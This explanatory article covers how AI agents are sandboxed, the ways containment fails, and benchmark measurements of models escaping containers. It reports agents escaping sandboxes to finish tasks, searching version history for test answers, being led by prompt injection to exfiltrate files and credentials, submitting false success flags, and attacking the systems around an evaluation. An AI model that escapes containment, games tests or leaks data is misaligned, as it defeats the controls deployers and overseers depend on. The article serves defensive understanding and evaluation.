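# Sandboxing of AI agents: what containment means, how it fails, and who is responsible when a sandbox is breached

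## What does it mean to contain an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that acts in many steps with little human direction. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment that limits what the program inside it can read, change and contact. Companies use sandboxes to contain agents, which means preventing them from affecting anything outside the boundary the company intended. Sandboxes are decades older than agents, but they drew wide public attention in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

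### What an agent is, and why it needs a computer

A large language model (LLM) on its own only produces text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows its definition of an agent from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Software around the model gathers the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and any stored notes, and passes them to the model as one text. The model then writes its next step. If that step is a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a file or runs a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes another step. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the number of steps reaches a cap.

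Engineers call the software around the model the harness. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability have come from changes to the model's surroundings rather than to the model itself. The harness matters for containment because the model never acts on the computer directly. The model can output a request for any action, but the effect depends on which requests the harness runs and where it runs them.

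Suppose a programmer at a web shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the checkout page. The agent downloads the project, installs the software packages it depends on, edits two files, runs the tests and submits the change for review. Most of these ordinary steps open access that the bug fix does not need. Installing a package can run code that strangers wrote. The tests start other programs, which can read any file the agent's user account can read. Submitting the change requires a credential (a password, token or key that grants access), which may well also give access to the shop's other projects.

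The programmer could approve every command by hand, but that approach has a poor record. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. The more prompts users saw, the less attention they paid to each. Approval also covers only the start of a command. Someone who agrees to "run the tests" has not seen what the tests will do.

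A sandbox limits both the command an agent runs and any process that command starts. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the restrictions in its coding agent, Claude Code, apply to every script and program that a command starts. Anthropic also reports that permission prompts in its internal use fell by 84% once the sandbox was on.

For the checkout bug, the sandbox has to let in the project folder, the packages and the testing tools, and the harness needs a connection to the model. The programmer's keys, the other folders on the machine and most of the internet should stay out of reach. The agent's changes should stay inside until someone has reviewed them. The credential is harder to handle, because the agent needs it to deliver the fix but shouldn't hold it. In the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic keeps the real credential outside the sandbox and gives the agent a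 limited substitute. An intermediary server attaches the real one only after checking that the agent is sending its work to the agreed place.

### Three things a sandbox can protect

One purpose of a sandbox is to protect the host (the machine the agent runs on) and everyone else who uses it. When Claude runs code for users of the chat site claude.ai, it runs on company servers, and Anthropic explains that the sandbox there protects the company's infrastructure and keeps customers apart from one another. Claude Code, by contrast, runs on a user's machine, so its sandbox protects that user's files.

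Outsiders also need protection, and securing the host does little for them. An agent that cannot read any files on the programmer's laptop can still attack a website elsewhere if it has an open network connection. But limits on files and limits on the network depend on each other. Anthropic gives the example of an agent manipulated by prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions in the material it reads. Without network limits, the agent could send the user's keys to a stranger, and without file limits, it could tamper with files to escape the sandbox and gain network access.

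The remaining purpose is to keep a test valid. Developers run agents in sandboxes to measure their abilities and behavior, and the results are invalid if the agent can find the answers or alter the record. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) set out requirements for a container in which to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks. The container should block unintended channels in and out, keep the logs beyond the system's control, and let testers repeat a run exactly. It should also prevent simultaneous tests from communicating and allow testers to reset the hardware to a clean state afterwards. They point out that disconnecting a computer from every network does not protect the integrity of the test data.

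A test can go wrong in this way without harming anyone. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. The searches didn't damage the host, and no outsider noticed them, but the score no longer measured coding skill.

### From the confinement problem to the AI box

The theory of containment starts with *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which imagines a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Even if the system blocks all unauthorised access, the program may pass the customer's data to the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the bad output as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

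Lampson then listed ways the program could leak data. It could write to a file that its owner can read later. It could encode data in the bill for its services, which the owner is entitled to see. It could also vary how hard it works the machine, so that another program can read a message in the changing speed. He called the bill a legitimate channel and the changes in speed a covert channel, one not intended to carry information.

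Total isolation, which forbids a confined program to call any other program, would stop every leak. Lampson dismissed it as "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed trusting the core of the operating system, confining everything else the program calls, and letting the customer dictate what passes through the remaining channels. Where that takes too many resources, the customer can settle for limiting how much leaks, so confinement in this scheme is a matter of degree. He added that a program that works unconfined may not work at all under confinement.

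Developers of everyday software later adopted the idea and called it sandboxing, after the play area where children can build and wreck things without consequences. Browsers badly needed it because almost any web page can carry a stranger's code. Java ran small programs from web pages in a sandbox, and Chrome and Firefox now use operating system features to restrict the code they run. Phones restrict apps in much the same way.

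A separate debate concerned machines that did not yet exist. In 1993 the engineer Eric Drexler held that people could confine superhuman AI and use its results safely. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner, with years of their own time to think, would find a way out. The argument is only as strong as its premise that the machine would be vastly faster or more intelligent than its keepers.

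In 2002, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky tested whether a boxed AI could persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. He played the AI in two private text chats, with another person as the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours, and would receive $10 in one test and $20 in the other if the AI stayed in. Babcock and colleagues report that Yudkowsky persuaded people to let him out, and that others later repeated the result. Yudkowsky has kept the conversations secret and calls the outcome "strictly anecdotal evidence". That seems right, because we know only that some people gave way to a human persuader, not how often that would happen or why.

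Philosophers looked for a safer design in the "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, but *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) found considerable difficulties even with this design. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports a general consensus that confinement cannot last, and quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as saying that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". It would be pointless because a system that lets out no information is of no use to its owner.

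The same survey reproduces a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that the containment problem has no general solution. The proof uses a program that runs a second program and does harm if and only if the second one finishes. A procedure that could determine whether any given program does harm could therefore also determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

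The result is correct, but it has less bearing on sandboxes than it may seem. It shows that no procedure can perfectly separate harmful programs from harmless ones in advance. A sandbox with no network connection does not need to separate them, because it blocks network access for every program. As in Lampson's trade-off, harmless programs lose that access too.

Babcock and colleagues shifted the dispute to how much of a burden containment imposes. They called a measure light if it burdens developers about as much as adopting a software library, and heavy if it cripples the system's usefulness, as restricting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers would. They proposed looking for lighter measures that would still reduce the risk. A follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), linked the old debate to practical sandboxing software and treated "boxing", "confinement"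 and "containment" as synonyms. Today's agents are less restricted than most of the debaters imagined. They pictured an AI that communicated through a text terminal, but companies now give agents a command line because an agent without access to other software can't fix bugs.

### When the program inside can search for a way out

Most sandboxes were developed for code that was complete before it ran. An attacker who writes a malicious web page has to guess the browser's defences beforehand, and the attack fails if the guess is wrong. An agent writes its commands as it runs. When one fails, it reads the error message and tries something else, and it can continue for hours. Babcock and colleagues considered malware containment the closest well-studied problem to AI containment, but judged that no existing mechanism was adequate by itself.

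An agent also doesn't need to want freedom in order to escape. The same paper describes an imaginary AI whose only goal is a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. It explores the game and finds bugs, which it treats as part of the game world, just like jumping. Some bugs let it control the simulated game console, where it can get higher scores. It then uses flaws in the console software to reach the computer running it, still only to raise its score.

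This was a thought experiment in 2016, but ten years later Anthropic reported that Claude models had "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. Its engineers add that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. In the checkout example, an agent whose tests need a blocked package might look for another way to fetch it.

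This makes testing hazardous. To learn whether an agent can break out, testers have to run it, and the sandbox has to hold even if the agent is more capable than they expected.

### Escape, failure and alignment

A sandbox escape happens when a program gets past a working boundary by defeating or misusing part of it. Containment failure is a broader term that covers any unintended effect outside the boundary, including cases where someone set the boundary up wrongly or forgot to set it up. If the web shop's sandbox is mistakenly given open internet access and the agent uses it to disrupt another company's server, that is a containment failure but not a sandbox escape.

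A sandbox's boundary can hold and still fail to contain an agent, as happened with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Hidden instructions in a file led the agent to send other files from the user's folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter had to allow traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product cannot run without them. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic writes. Lampson described a similar leak, in which a program hides data in a bill it is allowed to send. The filter did what its makers had designed it to do, although one could argue that the agent escaped by misusing it, and the line is not perfectly sharp. The makers' mistake was to treat an approved address as a safe destination, when approval allowed everything that a program can do at that address.

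Containment also differs from alignment, which concerns what an agent tries to do rather than what it can reach. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* similarly distinguishes capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it wants (both terms are explained in the reading guide *Superintelligence 13*). Training is a form of motivation selection, and its effects are probabilistic. For example, Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark show that single attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but 5–6% succeeded when attackers had a hundred tries and could adapt.

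An agent's good intentions also don't prevent harm when it has no reason to be suspicious. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a set of routine-looking instructions, which included sending the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have done so too, and that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped it. But containment cannot prevent harm that an agent does within its permissions, such as ruining a checkout page it is allowed to edit.

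### The parties involved

The developer is the organisation that trains and supplies a model. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the model or agent to use, which in the running example is the web shop. An outside evaluator, independent of the developer, tests a model or checks the developer's own tests. Infrastructure suppliers provide what the agent runs on, such as rented servers or the software that isolates one program from another. An affected third party has not agreed to any of this and may first learn of the agent from its own server logs.

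These roles overlap. A developer that tests its own model before release also runs it, so it chooses the sandbox, the network rules and the credentials. OpenAI was in that position in July 2026, with Hugging Face as the third party. When a customer runs an agent on its own machines, the customer makes many of those choices, but the developer has still shaped the model's tendencies.

A single leak can involve several parties. In the Cowork case, an attacker wrote the hidden instructions and the user's folder held the file containing them. A network filter that Anthropic built let the data out, while the third-party isolation software did not fail.

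## How is an agent's sandbox built, and what does each layer stop?

A sandbox is usually a stack of separate restrictions, often from different makers, which is why one part of Cowork's sandbox could fail while another kept working. One layer hides files and another blocks connections, and each has its own gaps and drawbacks.

Each layer should follow the principle of least privilege, which gives a program access only to what it needs for its task. Pirch and colleagues give the example of an agent's weather tool, which doesn't need access to private email. Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs because an agent picks its steps as it goes. Whoever sets up the sandbox can't know exactly what the agent will need, so they have to guess. If they allow too little, people notice because the work stops, but excess access can go unnoticed for months.

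### Operating-system limits

Programs open files, start other programs and use the network by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The lightest sandboxes make the kernel reject some of these calls.

On Linux, a namespace gives a group of programs its own view of part of the machine, such as its folders or network connections, and the programs can't use anything outside that view. Anthropic says that when Claude Code's sandbox is on, each command on Linux runs in a network namespace with no connection to the user's network. Resource quotas, which Linux applies through control groups, cap the memory and processor time a group of programs can use. Quotas keep a runaway loop from freezing the machine, but they don't protect secrets, and they can also stop legitimate heavy work. Each session in Claude Code's cloud service gets about 16 GB of memory, and Anthropic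 warns that the system may stop large builds that need much more.

A system-call filter reduces the number of ways to attack the kernel. Linux offers about 400 system calls. Kerrisk (2023), in *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface*, points out that each one is a possible route of attack, although most programs use only a few. Blocking the rest prevents a program from exploiting any flaws in them. But according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox", only a tool for building one. The filter can check which call a program makes and the values it passes directly, but it can't follow references to text stored elsewhere in memory, which is how programs pass file names. It can stop a program from opening any files, but it can't let the program open the checkout page while blocking access to the programmer's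 keys.

These limits barely slow a program down, but they break some tools. Docker, a common program for running containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so people who need it have to run it outside. The larger weakness is that all programs on the machine still share one kernel, so a flaw in how the kernel handles a permitted call can give a program control of the host.

### Containers and virtual machines

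A container combines these limits with its own set of files, so a program inside seems to have a machine to itself. Containers start fast and are easy to delete, but an ordinary container shares the host's kernel. For code that runs in claude.ai, Anthropic uses gVisor, container software that handles most system calls itself instead of passing them to the host.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. An agent that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. Anthropic rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest way to isolate Claude Code. Full virtual machines are slow to start, so some services use micro VMs, which are small and built to start quickly. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a service from Alibaba that gives every agent session its own virtual machine and destroys the machine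 when the session ends.

Virtual machines have drawbacks besides slow starts. Cowork at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, and the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's control loop out and left only code execution inside. Anthropic says Cowork sessions now run on its servers by default. Customers' security teams also complained that their monitoring software couldn't detect activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

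A virtual machine doesn't limit network access on its own. The coding tool Cursor runs its cloud agents in isolated virtual machines and gives them internet access by default, though customers can restrict it.

### File-system limits

The safest way to protect a folder is to leave it outside the sandbox. For folders the agent needs, Cowork lets users choose read-only access, full access, or a middle setting that lets the agent change files but not delete them.

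Claude Code's local sandbox restricts writing much more than reading. Commands can change files only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user adds, but by default they can read almost the whole computer. Anthropic warns that this includes files that hold credentials, and the user has to list the ones to hide. Commands need to read tools and libraries outside the project but seldom need the programmer's keys, so this default falls well short of least privilege.

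A script that an agent edits inside the sandbox may later run outside it with no restrictions. For this reason, OpenAI's *Permissions*, a documentation page for the company's coding agent Codex, advises care with scripts, build steps and startup files. Both companies also write-protect certain files inside the project folder, including their agents' own settings, because an agent that could edit those might loosen its own limits. They can't write-protect the checkout code, since editing it is the agent's job. If the programmer runs the new code on the laptop without reading it, the sandbox no longer protects the laptop.

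### Egress rules

Egress is network traffic leaving the sandbox. The strictest rule is to allow none. The usual compromise is an allowlist, which permits traffic only to named destinations. A proxy server outside the sandbox enforces the list. Programs inside can reach the network only through the proxy, which checks each connection's destination before forwarding any traffic.

That check can be shallow. Claude Code's proxy, for example, normally relies on the host name that the program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic cautions that a program could disguise its real destination, and that data could leak through a broad entry on the list of allowed sites, such as github.com. To fix the Cowork leak, Anthropic added a second proxy that inspects requests to the company's servers and rejects any that lack the session's token.

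An approved domain name may also lead to a machine inside the company's own network. Codex has an optional proxy that looks up each name and refuses private addresses, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says this reduces the risk without eliminating it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says Codex's cloud version can also restrict agents to the types of web request that fetch data. This blocks ordinary uploads, but an agent can still send out some information in the address of a page it requests.

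Filtering also prevents programs that can't use a proxy, including most database software, from reaching even approved destinations.

Coding agents often need network access just to fetch packages. A company can then block the public internet and let the agent connect only to a package mirror, an internal server that supplies them. This stops the agent from contacting outside servers directly, but the company has to maintain the mirror, and the mirror still needs a source for its packages.

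### Credentials and approvals

Anthropic's method of keeping the real GitHub credential outside the sandbox also works for other services. In Claude Code's cloud version, users can store a key that a proxy adds to requests only after they leave the virtual machine. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts. AgentBay grants access through tokens that expire quickly and carry limited permissions, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen token and how much damage they can do with it.

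An agent that never sees a key can still misuse the access the key provides. Anthropic's GitHub proxy blocks the deletion of branches, which are parallel versions of a project, and serves only the repositories attached to the session. But Anthropic points out that the proxy doesn't limit which branches the agent can update. Unless the web shop has protected the main version on GitHub, the agent could push an untested fix straight to it. Hiding keys also breaks some connections. For example, certain requests to Amazon's cloud fail because they carry a signature that the proxy cannot recompute.

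Approval is for actions that fixed rules can't sort into safe and unsafe. Because people routinely approve most requests, OpenAI and Anthropic now offer a second model as the reviewer. Codex's reviewer checks for risks such as data leaks, destructive actions and attempts to find credentials, and the action does not run if the review breaks down. It reviews only requests that already need approval, such as those to go beyond the sandbox, so ordinary actions inside the sandbox run without review. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, a model that judges whether an action is safe. Anthropic estimates that it catches about 83% of overeager actions before they happen. Roughly one in six still gets through, so there is good reason to keep a layer underneath that doesn't depend on judgement.

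### Why every route has to pass through the limit

Pirch and colleagues observe that a sandbox is effective only if it mediates all the relevant effects. Suppose the web shop blocks its agent's commands from using the internet. The agent may also have a tool for fetching web pages, or a link to the company's chat system through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, MCP being a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. If either one runs outside the sandbox, the agent can still send data out.

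Several commercial products have gaps of this kind, and their makers document them. Claude Code's local sandbox covers the commands the agent runs in a shell and the programs those commands start. The agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so hiding a file from shell commands doesn't hide it from the file-reading tool. MCP servers on the machine run with the user's full access. GitHub uses a firewall to limit its Copilot coding agent's internet access, but it doesn't cover MCP servers or the steps that prepare the environment. GitHub advises against treating the firewall as a comprehensive security solution. Codex's permission profiles don't cover MCP servers or browser tools, which are subject to other controls.

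A single opening can also undo several limits at once. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command effectively has access to the host if it can reach the host's Docker control channel.

Putting the whole agent inside the boundary, along with its tools, is more reliable. Pirch and colleagues compared four open-source agents and found that only NemoClaw, which runs the entire agent in a sandbox, filtered network traffic across all channels. For Claude Code sessions that skip permission prompts, Anthropic tells users to isolate the whole program with a container, a virtual machine or a wrapper. The drawback is that every file and connection the tools need must then be inside the boundary or have a permitted way through it.

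### How Codex and Claude Code compare

Willison (2026) complains that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. OpenAI and Anthropic do publish detailed documentation for their coding agents, and it shows that the two companies chose different defaults.

| | Codex on a laptop | Claude Code on a laptop | Codex in the cloud | Claude Code in the cloud |
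|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Operating-system limits | Operating-system limits, for shell commands only | Container | Virtual machine |
| On by default? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Network access at the start | Off | With the sandbox on, no approved sites | On during setup, then off | Package registries and other listed sites |
| If the computer can't enforce the limits | Refuses to run the command | Runs the command without a sandbox | Does not apply | Does not apply |

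On a laptop, Codex has the safer defaults. A Claude Code user who never turns on the sandbox relies on permission prompts, or on whatever has replaced them. The last row of the table also matters, because a missing component can keep a sandbox from starting while the user believes it is running. Claude Code has a setting that makes it exit in that case, but it is off by default.

Both products let users remove the limits. Codex has a mode called "danger-full-access", which a user can combine with a setting that turns off all approval requests. OpenAI explains that even a smaller change, turning on network access for local commands without also turning on the filtering proxy, lets those commands contact any outside address.

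In Claude Code, the sandbox and the permission prompts are separate controls. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, and normally a person or a classifier decides whether to allow it. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the command runs outside without approval, and sandboxed commands can reach sites that are not on the allowlist. Users can prevent both with one setting that forbids the retry and another that strictly enforces the allowlist.

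Employers can make some of these choices for their programmers. Administrators of Claude Code can require the sandbox, forbid the retry and lock the list of approved sites. OpenAI requires its own staff to keep Codex inside the sandbox, where it can reach expected sites but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. That is looser than Codex's default of no network access, presumably because OpenAI's engineers need some sites every day.

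### Installing a package, four ways

Suppose the checkout bug comes from the shop's own currency-conversion code, and the agent decides to replace it with a public package. A package manager downloads the package and everything it depends on, and may run code from each of them during installation. That code runs under the same restrictions as the agent's other commands. In Codex, for example, package managers inherit the sandbox's boundaries, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. The damage a malicious package could do therefore depends mostly on which files it can read and what network access it has.

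With direct internet access, the installation almost always works, because the agent can get any version from any site and read the installation instructions online. But a malicious package could send whatever it can read to any server, and a web page could give the agent hostile instructions. Only the limits on files and credentials would still protect the shop's secrets, and nothing would protect outsiders.

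An allowlist of package registries, the public sites that distribute packages, keeps nearly all of that convenience. The protection it adds depends on what is on the list. OpenAI's preset for common dependencies has about 70 domains, including the main domains of Google and GitHub. Anthropic's default list for cloud sessions covers every address under Amazon's main cloud domain, where anyone can rent storage. These lists block most of the internet, but they still allow some places where a stranger can receive data. The shop could cut the list to the one registry it uses, but that would not protect it from a malicious package in that registry.

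With a mirror, the agent contacts only the company's own server. GitHub's instructions for Copilot use an internal package server as their example, and a company can narrow the rule to one project's folder on it. The company would also have to turn off the recommended list of public registries, which is on by default. The important choice is how the mirror gets its packages. If staff add only packages they have checked, the agent may have to wait for someone to add the currency package. If the mirror fetches packages on request, the agent rarely waits, but the mirror has an internet connection and takes requests from inside the sandbox, so a flaw in it could give the agent a way out. OpenAI's agents misused a package mirror in July 2026. A mirror that fetches on request is part of the boundary and needs as much scrutiny as the proxy.

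The last option is an offline image, a saved copy of the environment with the packages already installed. The agent works from this copy without a network, so neither it nor a malicious package can send anything out over the internet. Codex's cloud version comes close to this by default, because it installs packages first and then runs the agent without internet access. Some of the risk moves to the setup stage, when a malicious package could use the internet connection and any secrets the user has configured. However, people choose what to install at that stage, and no agent is running yet that could be misled.

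Claude Code's cloud version also saves a copy of the prepared environment and reuses it for about a week. But its network setting applies to the setup script too, so installations fail if the user chooses no network access, as Anthropic notes. A fully offline session can use only the tools Anthropic has already installed and packages stored in the project itself.

An offline image would be enough for most of the work on the checkout page, because the project already lists the packages it uses. For the currency package, which isn't on that list, the agent can name the package and stop, and the programmer can check it and rebuild the image. That delay is reasonable for a shop that adds a package every few months. A team whose agents need new packages every day would probably do better with a mirror of checked packages, if someone has time to keep it up to date.

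## Can current models break out of a sandbox when told to?

A layer that stops one agent may not stop a more capable one, so anyone setting up a sandbox needs some idea of how good current models are at getting out. Researchers can measure this ability by telling a model to escape and counting how often it succeeds. These tests don't measure how likely a model is to try when nobody has asked it to.

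A model can become better at hacking while becoming less inclined to break out of a sandbox. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra, a model that is much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the systems around the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never tried. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports a separate Anthropic test of inclination, in which recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases.

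A company deploying an agent is safer planning around the agent's ability to break out than its inclination to do so. An attacker can use prompt injection to tell the agent to break out, and the agent's own inclinations may then matter little.

### The design of SandboxEscapeBench

In March 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released SandboxEscapeBench, the first benchmark devoted to escapes from containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox within a sandbox, in which the model works in a container that runs inside a virtual machine. A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, away from the testers' own computers.

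The testers put a short text, called the flag, in a file on the virtual machine, where nothing inside the container should be able to read it. To succeed, the model has to submit the exact text. The check has to be this strict because some models claim to have succeeded when they haven't. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run.

The instructions present the exercise as authorised security research. They tell the model that it is in a container and has to reach the file, but not which weakness it can use to escape. The model gets a command line and, in most scenarios, full administrator rights inside the container. It has an internet connection but no search tool. Nobody watches for an attack or tries to stop one, so the model doesn't need to hide what it is doing.

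The testers deliberately put a weakness in each of the 18 scenarios. Four scenarios concern orchestration software, which manages groups of containers. Eight concern the runtime (the software that starts and runs a container) and its settings. The other six concern the host's kernel.

The kind of weakness matters more than the layer when interpreting the scores. Eight scenarios involve misconfigurations, such as a container with far more privileges than it needs. The other ten involve flaws in particular versions of software. These flaws were all published between 2016 and 2024, and all have a known exploit. No scenario requires the model to discover a new flaw, or zero-day. Marchand and colleagues left out zero-days because they are an open-ended and shifting target, whereas a fixed set of weaknesses lets testers compare models.

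A security expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5 by how long it would take a professional who knows container escapes. Level 1 covers obvious misconfigurations that take less than ten minutes, and level 2 covers well-known techniques that take up to half an hour. Level 3 requires specific knowledge or several steps. Levels 4 and 5 involve complex flaws that could take up to two hours. All six scenarios at levels 1 and 2 are misconfigurations, and all five at levels 4 and 5 are published flaws. Two more experts rated the scenarios independently, and the three ratings for each scenario were within two points of each other.

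### Results in March 2026

The researchers tested nine models, normally with five runs per scenario and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, escaping in about half of all runs. The smallest model, GPT-5-nano, escaped in 10%.

At levels 1 and 2, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded every time. One of the level 1 scenarios is a container that can reach the host's Docker control channel, the opening Anthropic warns Claude Code users about. Eight of the nine models escaped through it in all five runs, and even GPT-5-nano, a weak model, did so in three. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* points out that such mistakes are easy to make in developers' tools, improvised test setups and hastily built prototypes.

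At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in about 41% of runs, and all their successes came from the same three of the seven scenarios. Two of those involved containers with excessive privileges, and the third involved a published kernel flaw. Both models failed all five runs of each of the other four scenarios, but by the paper's own confidence intervals, a model that fails five out of five runs could still have a true success rate of up to 43%.

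AISI reported in March that no model had solved the hardest scenarios, but the paper's full results list two successful runs by Claude Opus 4.5 in one level 5 scenario. During the benchmark's development, the same model had solved that scenario through a different old flaw that the researchers had left in by accident. This may explain the discrepancy.

Models found four such unintended routes during development. Two used default login details on the virtual machine, and two used a known kernel flaw other than the one being tested. The researchers closed all four and then read through successful runs to look for more. AISI acknowledges that even security-conscious people leave gaps when they design container setups.

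GPT-5.2's low score partly reflects reluctance to attempt an escape. It escaped in only 27% of runs, roughly half the rate of the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But it also gave up early in 92% of its failed runs, and in nearly half of all its runs it produced some form of refusal, typically a demand for proof of authorisation. The Claude models hardly ever refused and generally kept trying until they ran out of tokens. Someone who could overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance might find it more capable than the 27% implies.

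### How much the computing budget matters

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. This pattern holds for the scenarios combined, but not necessarily for each one. A model may fail at a scenario repeatedly with a small budget and succeed with a larger one, so Marchand and colleagues caution against treating early failures as evidence that a weakness is safe.

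An agent can use extra tokens for one long attempt or many short ones. In one scenario, the successful runs all used about the same number of tokens, which suggests that the model needed a minimum amount of work to escape. In another, the number varied widely, so several short attempts may work better than one long one. Many runs cost about a dollar, so repeated attempts are cheap. An agent with an independent 20% chance of escaping on each attempt has about a two-in-three chance of escaping at least once in five attempts.

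The researchers also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 after telling them what the weakness was. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hint helped both models greatly, so at that stage the main obstacle was finding the weakness rather than exploiting it. With more tokens, GPT-5 did about as well without the hint, but the hint still roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on hard scenarios. Keeping a sandbox's details secret may therefore slow an agent down, but it is poor protection against one that can keep working.

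### Later models

The March scores were out of date within about two months. Marchand and colleagues updated the paper with results for four newer models, which could use up to 100 million tokens per run. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model escaped.

| Model | Tokens per run | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 87 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
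| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 14 | 52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100 | 87 | 66 | 0 | 47 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 69 | 0 | 33 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 71 | 0 | 47 | 68 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 86 | 30 | 87 | 84 |

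Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, escaped at least once in every scenario. The paper compares this 100% with 56% for Claude Opus 4.5, but the 56% is a share of individual runs, so the comparison overstates the newer model's advantage. The comparable figures in the table are 84% and 52%. Even these are not quite fair, because the newer models had 40 times the token budget, and a larger budget raises scores. But budget can't explain the whole difference, because Claude Mythos Preview also did much better than the three other models that had 100 million tokens.

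The difficulty ratings don't match the new results well. All four newer models did better at level 5 than at level 4, where three of them never succeeded. Level 4 has only two scenarios, both about orchestration software, so this may be a quirk of those two. The time a human professional needs may also be a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model.

The longer runs also produced a new kind of failure, in which a model crashed its sandbox while trying to exploit it and could do nothing more. This happened in all 14 of Claude Mythos Preview's failed runs and in 47% to 65% of the other three models' failures. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's access. That is reasonable for judging danger, but it means the 84% success rate is probably too low as a measure of technical skill.

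A benchmark that one model has solved completely can't measure how much better the next one is. AISI keeps a private set of scenarios. Models have continued to improve since the spring, and Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from later in 2026, have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it has released.

### What the scores mean for a well-kept system

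Every scenario has a way out because the testers put one there, so a score of 84% doesn't mean that Claude Mythos Preview would escape from 84% of real sandboxes. If the web shop's container had only the privileges it needed, and its host had all the current security fixes, none of the 18 weaknesses would be present. An agent would then have to find an unpublished flaw. The benchmark doesn't test that, and it doesn't cover monitoring or attacks on a hypervisor either. The results apply most directly to ordinary Docker containers, which a lot of open-source agent software relies on. Large cloud providers typically separate customers with micro VMs or gVisor instead.

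In spring 2026, outside testers found an early version of Claude Mythos Preview highly capable of escaping sandboxes through known flaws and misconfigurations, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The model found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. These results are a lower bound on its ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit.

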